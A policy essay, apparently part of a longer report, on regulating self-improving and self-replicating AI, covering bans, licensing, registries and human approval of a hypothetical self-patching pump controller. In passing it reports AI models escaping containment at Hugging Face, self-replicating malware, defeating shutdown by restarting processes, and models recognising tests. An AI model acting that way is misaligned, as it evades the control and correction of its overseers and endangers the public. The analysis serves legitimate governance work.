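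Any approval rule also needs a default for when nobody answers. If silence counts as consent, the controller can proceed without human review, which defeats the purpose of the rule. Treating silence as refusal leaves a known flaw open until morning. The controller could instead disconnect the vulnerable part and run the pumps on the simple backup until an engineer responds, though this works only if the backup can keep them running for several hours.

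### Do approvers catch mistakes?

There are good reasons to doubt that people will keep reading carefully when nearly everything they see is fine, although sometimes they do. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output automation bias. Since the 1990s, experiments with simulated cockpits have found that people with an automated aid can miss problems that the aid fails to flag, even when other instruments show those problems.

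Article 14 requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness alone may not change what overseers do. HumanXAI (2026) summarises an analysis of the article by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who concludes that empirical evidence suggests human oversight has significant limits, partly because of this bias. The summary gives no figures, so it does not show how strongly the bias would affect someone reviewing code.

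Human oversight worked in one of the July 2026 incidents and failed in another. The software maintainer in the UK institute's test refused the malicious code, but OpenAI's on-call staff let their test continue after a security alert. The maintainer knew the project well and was judging a single contribution from a stranger. An engineer approving a trusted controller's thirtieth patch of the night is in a much worse position to catch a bad one.

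IMDA recommends auditing human oversight regularly, and its May revision added monitoring of how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Override rates can be hard to interpret. Suppose the controller proposes 1,200 patches a month and 2% of them are bad. An engineer who catches 80% of the bad ones and rejects no good ones will stop about 19 bad patches a month and approve 98.4% of all patches. An engineer who approves every patch without reading it will stop none, but the two approval rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points.

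Response times are more informative in extreme cases, since nobody can check 200 lines of code in four seconds. The firm could also add deliberately faulty patches to the queue, block them from reaching the pumps, and count how many the engineer rejects. If the engineer caught 15 out of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. This measure is rough, but unlike a signature on an approval form, it tests whether the engineer catches mistakes.

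## What would a ban on self-improvement or self-replication prohibit?

What a ban would prohibit depends heavily on its wording. A rule that no AI may improve itself without human help would stop an AI pump controller from patching its own security flaws. A rule against only recursive self-improvement would still let the controller copy itself to any server it could reach. Scientists and US lawmakers have proposed versions of both rules, but Congress has passed none.

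### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They meant this to cover exact copies as well as new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

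The wording is strict in two ways. The word "able" means that a system could fall under the ban even if it has never copied itself. The words "and assistance" mean that a person must take part in the process as well as approve it. An engineer who approved a month of the controller's patches in advance would have given approval but no assistance.

A legislature that copied the sentence into law would create a very wide offence. It would be unfair to read the statement as a finished statute, though, because it has no legal force and the scientists also called for work on how to apply the red lines in practice.

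### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the most direct ban. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), his bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement and bar a model from altering its main goals, containment or shutdown mechanism on its own. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

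The bill would create an agency to license the training and deployment of models. Independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to the agency. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

As of 29 September, Khanna had not yet introduced the planned bill. Stan had not seen its text and relied on CNBC's report of a summary, so the actual wording may be narrower or broader than described here.

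### The Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it has three main parts:

- a permanent ban on any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity;
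- a pause on work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and clear rules;
- after the pause, a charter from the department for any company that builds or sells advanced AI.

A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

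The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed in September. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar published when they announced the bill covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reports on the bill as introduced refer only to systems that exceed human ability. The older wording is much broader, since it would include a system about as capable as an ordinary person, and perhaps a weaker one that could easily rewrite itself to reach that level.

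It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that can resist being switched off. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban, so a developer could not build one at all. The summary leaves this ability out of the definition and has the new agency supervise its removal, so a developer could presumably keep the system once the ability was gone.

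Accounts also conflict on whether the proposal would ban systems that can modify themselves. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to modify their own functions. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats the same capacity as a warning sign to watch for.

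The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes both the American effort and a parallel one in the UK.

### Monitoring instead of a ban

In August, U.S. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a much milder bill, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to assess trends in AI's abilities, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. It would not prohibit any AI system.

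The bill would also change the agreements under which NIST tests frontier models before release. A developer that signed one would have to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to build the model. The disclosure could include an estimate of how much of that work no person had reviewed. NIST would also have to test whether the model can do AI research by itself.

In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, Rep. George Whitesides argues that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly AI is taking over AI research. Figures on this would be useful even to supporters of a ban, who need some way to tell when a lab has crossed the line. The bill's weakness is that it doesn't require developers to sign an agreement. NIST could test a model only under an agreement that included the disclosure rule, so a company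 that disliked the rule could refuse to sign, and the government would lose the test results too.

PolicyRisk lists the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* as H.R. 10180, with the status "Introduced". The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

### California's proposed cap

California lawmakers may move sooner. On 7 December, state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with state attorney general Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may devote to recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. A state agency would adjust both limits every quarter, and independent evaluators would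 verify the companies' monthly reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

A cap on the share of its chips that a company may use for self-improvement does not limit the total number. If the cap were 10%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them this way, and 20,000 once it doubled its fleet. The agency could correct for this if it kept lowering the cap at the quarterly review.

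The waiting period directly slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Suppose a lab takes four months to build each model this way, and each model makes research 50% more productive. Three generations a year would multiply productivity by about 3.4. With a two-month wait after each model, the lab would have time for only two generations a year, which would multiply productivity by 2.25. Progress would continue, but people would have more time to examine each model before using it to build another.

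On the same day, a state senator introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. Federal law could override such measures. A bipartisan House draft from June would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

### The five repairs under each definition

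The table assumes that each rule applies to the pump controller. The last column shows which repairs involve a system's ability to modify its own functions, because the Sanders and Casar bill may ban systems with that ability.

| Repair | Beijing wording | Khanna's ban, as reported | Ability to modify own functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Restart a crashed process | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| (b) Patch a security flaw | Banned without a person's help | Allowed, unless the patch changes containment or shutdown controls | Yes |
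| (c) Retrain the fault detector | Banned without a person's help | Probably allowed | Yes |
| (d) Swap the underlying model | Banned without a person's help, if the new model is better | Unclear | Yes |
| (e) Copy itself to a second server | Banned without a person's help | Allowed | No |

The Harrigan and Whitesides bill would allow all five. At most, the coding agent's vendor might have to tell NIST how much of the agent other AI had built.

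In practice, the federal bans might not apply to the controller. Khanna's agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the Sanders and Casar pause depends on whether the computing power used in training exceeds a threshold. But if the firm built the controller around a large model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold, it might be selling "advanced AI" and need a charter, even though the controller only runs pumps.

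### Maintenance that a broad ban would catch

Under the Beijing wording, the controller could find a security flaw at night and write a correct patch, but it could not install the patch until an engineer arrived. The wording would also prohibit a phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary, because the keyboard improves itself without anyone approving each change.

The word "improve" is too narrow in another way, because a ban on improvement would not apply if the controller replaced its model with a cheaper, less reliable one. Writing "modify" instead would close that gap but would prohibit even more routine maintenance.

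A ban on systems modifying their own functions has a different problem, because the ability usually comes from how the components are connected. Almost any coding agent can rewrite the software around it if an engineer gives it permission to edit those files, but not otherwise. A regulator who tested only the agent would learn little about whether the finished controller had the forbidden ability.

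Even Khanna's narrower list could prohibit useful repairs. If the controller detected an intruder and tightened its own firewall, it would be changing a containment control. The drafters could avoid this by banning only changes that loosen a control, but a single patch can loosen one control and tighten another.

### Dangerous changes that a narrow ban would miss

The largest gap in Khanna's ban, as reported, is that it does not cover copying. The prototype virus that Clark describes breaks into computers and runs its models there, and it can do this without improving itself or changing its objective. The bill would separately add controls to stop models from escaping labs and roaming the internet, but the virus runs on machines outside any lab's control.

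The ban also covers changes to shutdown controls, but a system can defeat a shutdown without changing those controls. Repair (a) does so when it restarts a process that an engineer deliberately ended. It is also debatable whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face changed a control, since they got out by using flaws in their containment. A rule against changing or evading a control would cover the break-in, but the restart would still be a borderline case because the controller has no information that the process was ended deliberately.

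A third gap concerns recursive self-improvement. If a lab uses model A to design and train model B, model A does not change. The lab could therefore argue that no model had improved itself, even if B then built a stronger model C. The Beijing statement avoids this argument by also covering new systems of similar or greater ability, and the California bill, as Focal News describes it, covers AI systems that build more capable successors.

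This broader definition leaves open how much of the work AI must do for the ban to apply. Engineers might choose the research goals and approve each training run while AI writes all the code. A lab could avoid a ban on fully automated development by having one person press a button, while a ban on any use of AI in development would stop engineers at AI companies from using coding assistants.

### Act, capability or missing approval?

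Legislators can define the offence by what a system does, what it is able to do, or whether somebody approved it.

An offence based on an act is the easiest to prove. The controller's log would record when it changed its own stop mechanism. But proof of copying may come too late, because the copies would already be running. The law also has to hold a person responsible for the act, because it cannot punish a pump controller. Khanna's bill would punish employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. If the controller removed its own logging in a routine patch, no employee would have disabled anything. To close that gap, the offence would have to include letting a system make such a change.

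The main reason to want an offence based on capability is that it can apply before any harm occurs. This fits Cohen and colleagues' argument that some systems are too dangerous to test. But a ban on models "able" to copy themselves would probably make some products already on sale illegal, given how many replication tasks models completed in the *SOCK* benchmark. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because it may fail a test only because it lacks the right tools or recognises the test.

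Missing approval is easier to prove, because an operator either has permission or does not. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without first meeting its evaluation duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. A prosecutor would not have to show that the system was dangerous. An approval requirement could also allow the pump controller's night-time patches, if an approval could cover a class of repairs in advance. Its value depends on how carefully the approver reviews requests, and a company's own staff are a poor check on changes the company wants.

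For a system like the pump controller, the best option is probably a short list of acts that are unlawful without a named person's consent. Without that consent, the operator would commit an offence by letting the system alter its stop mechanism, permissions or governing rules, or copy itself to a machine the operator had not approved. Most patches, retraining and a backup copy on the utility's own server would stay lawful. Model swaps would need their own entry on the list, since a new model can behave very differently even if those controls stay the same.

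That list would do little about recursive self-improvement in a frontier lab, because a named person there would readily consent to every step. In that case, the approval would have to come from outside the company, as it would under Khanna's bill.

### The case for a ban

Some of the support comes from people who build these systems. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill and said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Fortune reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both work more closely with the technology than most people do, but their statements are opinions, and colleagues who work just as closely with it disagree.

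A much larger group has asked for something weaker. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Whitesides's office, the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Signing it does not commit anyone to a ban, but it suggests that many people in the industry would like the option of slowing down together, presumably because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

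Anthropic gave a reason to act early in June, when it warned that AI systems might build, test and improve themselves sooner than people expected. It presented data suggesting that its models had already sped up coding, debugging and research. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Axios that there are signs "AI progress is going to speed up in coming years". Faster coding doesn't prove that each improvement makes the next one easier, and a company that sells AI has some incentive to describe it as powerful. But METR, which is independent of Anthropic, later thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

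If the loop starts, Congress may be too slow to respond. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction. In that time, the hypothetical lab in the California example would have built another generation of models.

Sanders also argues that the companies have already accepted the principle. His office points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to halt or delay their work if it advanced faster than their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a good argument for making the promises enforceable, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only until their safeguards caught up.

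### The China objection

President Trump's main objection to controls on AI is that the United States is in a race. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins AI" wins, and that the country was ahead of China "by a lot". According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Khanna and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban both want such agreements, but their proposals would take effect without one.

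The objection is strongest against a narrow ban. If AI that improves AI will decide the race, a law that forbids only that would give up the most valuable part of the US lead. A ban broad enough to cover night-time patches would hurt the United States far less in the race, since China gains little when an American utility waits until morning to install a patch, but it would also have fewer benefits.

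Trump's claim of a large lead also weakens his argument, because a country that is far ahead can risk a short pause more easily than one that is level, although it cannot risk a permanent ban that its rival ignores. His objection is therefore much stronger against the permanent part of the Sanders and Casar bill than against Khanna's ban, which an agency could lift, or the California waiting period. Both countries would also be in danger if a self-improving system escaped control, whichever of them had built it. How much this matters depends on how likely such an escape is, and the two camps disagree about that more than they disagree about China.

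Some people who worry about superintelligence also stop short of calling for a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the administration in June to consider self-improvement in any voluntary federal testing. Casar argues against voluntary measures, saying that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

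### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, which Congress had not done (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

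California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid a practice that is unlawful or unfair, so the plaintiffs do not need a statute that bans self-improvement. Standing is a problem, however, because a private plaintiff must normally have lost money or property as a result of the practice, and most of the harm in this case lies in the future. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice, which may help the nonprofits.

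The warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the risk, but they don't show that continuing is legally unfair. The companies can reply that weighing a catastrophic risk against the benefits of AI is a job for legislators.

Bonta's office brought a narrower case against OpenAI the same month, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests during the summer, when its models breached Hugging Face. Focal News reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they reached outside networks. A court can decide Bonta's case by looking at what OpenAI did. To grant the nonprofits' request, a judge would have to order five companies to stop certain work, and would need a definition of that work, which Congress has not yet supplied.

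## How would government licensing work, and would it reach assembled systems?

A government licence would cover an assembled system like the pump controller only if it applied to running the system or to a particular use of it. Most proposals since 2023 would license the training or release of very large models, and the engineering firm neither trains nor releases such models. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general licensing law for AI models. But the US government took two models off the market in June and delayed the release of a third, and critics on both the left and the right say this amounts to licensing.

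Licensing may appeal to legislators who cannot define exactly what they want to ban. They can require permission for a broad activity and leave an agency to judge each case. The Khanna bill and the Sanders and Casar bill would both do this. The agency would then have to decide where to draw the line between what is allowed and what is not.

### The parts of a licence

A licensing law has to settle six matters, and the answers for a model differ from those for a working system.

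| Part | Licence for a large model | Licence for the pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed activity | Training or releasing the model | Running it on a public water supply |
| Threshold | Training computation, abilities or company revenue | People served, or power to change its own code |
| Evidence | Tests for dangerous abilities | Tests on simulated pumps and a list of permitted repairs |
| Conditions | Security for the weights, incident reports | A stop control it cannot edit, an engineer on call |
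| Inspection | Access to the developer's records and internal tests | Access to the change log and the site |
| Revocation | The developer stops serving the model | The utility switches to its simple backup control |

An authority will hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would cut off a town's water. A tested backup therefore makes the controller's licence enforceable and the pumps safer.

The incidents of July 2026 strengthened the case for inspection. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. For the controller, this would mean logging every patch and keeping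 the log where the controller cannot alter it.

### Scherer's certificates

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an early scheme that used liability instead of mandatory licensing. A new US agency would certify AI systems as safe. A company could still sell an uncertified system, but it would be strictly liable for any harm the system caused, and a victim could recover the full amount from any company that had developed, sold or operated it. With a certified system, the victim would have to prove negligence. If every company responsible for a certified system was insolvent, the agency would pay successful claimants from a fund.

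To get a certificate, a company would test its system in a closed environment, then give the agency the complete source code and the test results. The agency would also run its own tests. It could limit the certificate to certain settings, and it would use a faster procedure for new versions.

Scherer recognised that people may design the components of an AI system without coordinating. Letting a claimant recover in full from any company in the supply chain, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does, suits that situation well.

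The scheme handles self-modification poorly. If the system in an accident differed from the certified version, a court would determine when it had changed. Defendants involved before the change would keep their limited liability, and those involved after it would face strict liability. This works when a distributor alters a finished product. But when the pump controller patches itself, no new company is involved, and the engineering firm could lose its protection on the first night. The agency could prevent this by certifying the repair procedure along with the code, as vehicle regulators do. The court would then decide whether the patch had followed that procedure.

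The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability if they met safe-harbour requirements, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). That is a larger reward than Scherer proposed, since his plan would only have made certified developers harder to sue.

### The 2023 proposals

By 2023, the debate had moved from certifying finished systems to licensing the companies that make models. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He suggested testing for abilities such as self-replication, in which a model copies itself and escapes onto other machines.

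In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a fuller plan. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier models, and discussed enforcing the standards by requiring a licence to deploy such models, and possibly to develop them. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

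The senators' reference to high-risk uses could have covered AI at a waterworks, but the rest of the 2023 debate was mostly about developers. That focus made sense while few companies could train a leading model and most people used one through its developer's servers. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that it is hard to stop a model's abilities from spreading. Those abilities spread when people download open-weight models and assemble their own systems from them.

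### Duties without a licence

The laws that legislatures have actually passed require developers to test, publish and report, but not to wait for permission.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
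| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice commits to a written safety framework and to giving the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of release. The AI Office can ask questions about the report, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a response. The Commission can later fine the developer or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

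This arrangement puts the burden of acting on the authority. If the authority has too few staff to read the reports in time, risky models get through, whereas under a licence the same shortage would cause delay.

### Washington's unofficial licensing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on these models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

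Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

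Fortune (2026) reports that the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 in late June. On 30 June, it withdrew the licence requirement altogether. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including that it would proactively detect and address security risks. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

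OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-vetted partners. It did not want such vetting to become the norm for later releases, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad release in July.

Anthropic was literally subject to licensing for 18 days. Whether the United States now has a wider licensing system is more debatable. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to one, with the action against Anthropic serving as an implicit threat to other companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning think tank, also calls the programme involuntary. However, OpenAI received a request, not an order, and no company is known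 to have refused such a request. Two cases are weak evidence of a system, although companies may comply because they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

Of the six parts of a licence, the federal arrangement has conditions and a form of revocation, but no public threshold or standard of evidence. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The Center for American Progress fears that a president could favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with public disclosure and court review.

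The legal basis is also uncertain. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme without plausible backing in statute. Export-control law supplies a statute, but it is debatable whether letting someone query a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the weights never leave the company's servers. Another Just Security article views the June order more favourably, arguing that the order's benchmark is a sound foundation for mandatory review.

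The administration has kept to voluntary commitments since then. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In December, the signatories set deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee review. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

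A water utility is more likely to benefit from the June order than to be subject to its review process. The order directs federal agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered frontier models. The utility could receive one of the most capable models available, and the order sets no rules for the system an engineering firm builds around that model.

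### What thresholds miss

Suppose the firm chooses an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The firm fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of pump manuals and fault reports, which takes another 1.8 × 10¹⁹. It sells 200 controllers a year at $150,000 each.

| Test | Threshold | The firm's figure | Share of threshold |
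|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 27% |
| California's frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7% |
| EU guideline for modifying a model | One third of the original training, or 9 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% |
| California's large developer | $500 million in revenue | $30 million | 6% |

The EU guideline sets a threshold at which a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The firm could repeat its fine-tuning every night for a century without reaching it.

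If each controller serves 50,000 people, the firm's software would control the water of 10 million people after one year of sales. To cross the revenue threshold, the firm would have to sell more than 3,300 controllers a year, enough to serve about 167 million people. Revenue indicates fairly well whether a company can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of how many people depend on its product.

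Using a larger model does not bring the firm under the rules either. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the resulting duties fall on Meta. A system can also combine models that are each below the threshold. Four models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each add up to 3.2 × 10²⁵. A rule that counted their total would cover the controller, but it would also cover an office computer with four writing assistants.

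There is good reason to keep the thresholds, which focus scarce regulators on the few companies whose models could do the most damage. Their drafters never meant them to cover waterworks. The EU covers the waterworks controller separately through its high-risk rules, but the United States has no equivalent federal rules, so the gap there is wider. Lowering the thresholds would be a clumsy remedy, because a revenue limit of $30 million would bring in thousands of ordinary companies and still miss an ownerless agent with no revenue. A regulator could more usefully ask how many people a failure would affect, whether the system can edit its own code, and whether it can start copies of itself without a person.

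### Licensing the release of weights

A government could try to act earlier by requiring a licence to publish the weights of a capable model. The authority would have only one chance to refuse, because revoking the licence after publication would not remove the model from the engineering firm's servers. Khawam points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints".

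The industry is also divided over such limits. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's position, reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign.

In the United States, the First Amendment is a further obstacle to licensing. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film licensing schemes to provide a quick decision and prompt court review, and to place the burden of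 proof on the censor. A licence to run water-supply pumps would raise this problem much less, because it regulates what a system does rather than what anyone publishes.

### A licence for the job

US states already license the people who run public water systems. Federal guidelines from 1999 call for certification of staff who make decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health, and for a certified operator to be available on every shift. Operators qualify through an exam and experience, and must renew their certificates. The pump controller makes such decisions all night, so an occupation-style licence would require either the controller to qualify too or a certified person to take responsibility for it.

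Open weights cause little difficulty here, since the licence depends on the job the system does and not on who trained the model. Foreign hosting causes little difficulty either, because the pumps and the utility would still be in the country, and the state could order the utility to disconnect the controller's servers.

The analogy with human operators is weaker in other respects. Each person has to pass the exam, but a thousand copies of a controller could rely on a single exam. That reduces the testing needed, but a fault the exam missed would be in all thousand copies. Repair (d) would in effect replace the operator that passed the exam, so the licence should lapse unless the authority has approved the new model. The threat of losing a licence motivates a person who needs the income, but a controller has no income to lose, so the utility should hold the controller's licence and bear the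 loss.

At least one bill in Congress takes the opposite approach. Steptoe's tracker lists a proposal from Representative Kevin Mullin that would stop chatbots from implying they hold a professional licence.

Inspection would strain the regulator. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. Suppose one in five installed a self-maintaining controller, and a national inspectorate had 20 staff who each examined one system a week. They would complete about 1,000 inspections a year, enough to reach each controller once every ten years. At Hope's rate of nearly seven changes a day, a controller would change its code about 25,000 times between inspections. Inspectors would have to prioritize the riskiest sites, such as those where the controller had many failed patches or a recent model swap, and rely on automatic reports for the rest.

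### Registering every copy

Registration requires less of an operator than a licence does, because the operator only has to declare the system and name someone responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal registry that ties every AI agent to one or more identified people or companies. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, software would check those terms when the agent acts, and the responsible party's grant of authority could be revoked. The paper's definition of an agent includes a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system of several agents acting together.

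Repair (e) would therefore create a new registry entry, which a program could file in seconds. Deciding what to register is harder. The pump controller contains a coding agent, so it might need one entry or two, and each patch makes the description on file slightly less accurate. A registry that recorded only the owner would stay correct for years but would not show how the system had changed.

Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would make registration a condition of doing business. This could work for an agent that has to buy servers or sell services. It would do much less to restrain a controller that only sends commands to pumps its owner already controls, and nothing to stop an unregistered copy on a hijacked computer. Only businesses that checked registration would refuse an unregistered agent abroad. Blycha and colleagues warn that if states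 adopt legal and technical controls too slowly, unregistered agents able to replicate could contribute to broad economic instability. Their proposed architecture has not yet been validated empirically.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can reliably distinguish machines that copy themselves too readily from machines that work properly, the over-copying machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. This is an extreme result from a simple model, not a forecast, but it supports the aim of telling agents apart and suggests that a registry would have to record how an agent behaves as well as who owns it.

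Registration is the cheapest of these options for an under-resourced regulator to run, but one of the hardest to verify. Ten thousand controllers that each copied themselves twice a month would generate 240,000 entries a year. Software can store them all, but staff would have to find the operators who never file.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers could identify their customers before renting them servers, much as banks do before opening accounts. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models that could assist malicious hacking.

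Checks on all customers would affect Automaton, whose cloud service lets software rent a server without a human opening an account, but would barely affect the utility, which already pays for its account under its own name. They would also help a government act more precisely. In June, Anthropic shut out every user because it could not tell which were foreign.

Open-weight models limit what these checks can achieve. At four bits per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter model in the pump example needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card and can run without a rented server. Clark's prototype virus also avoids the checks, by using its victims' computers.

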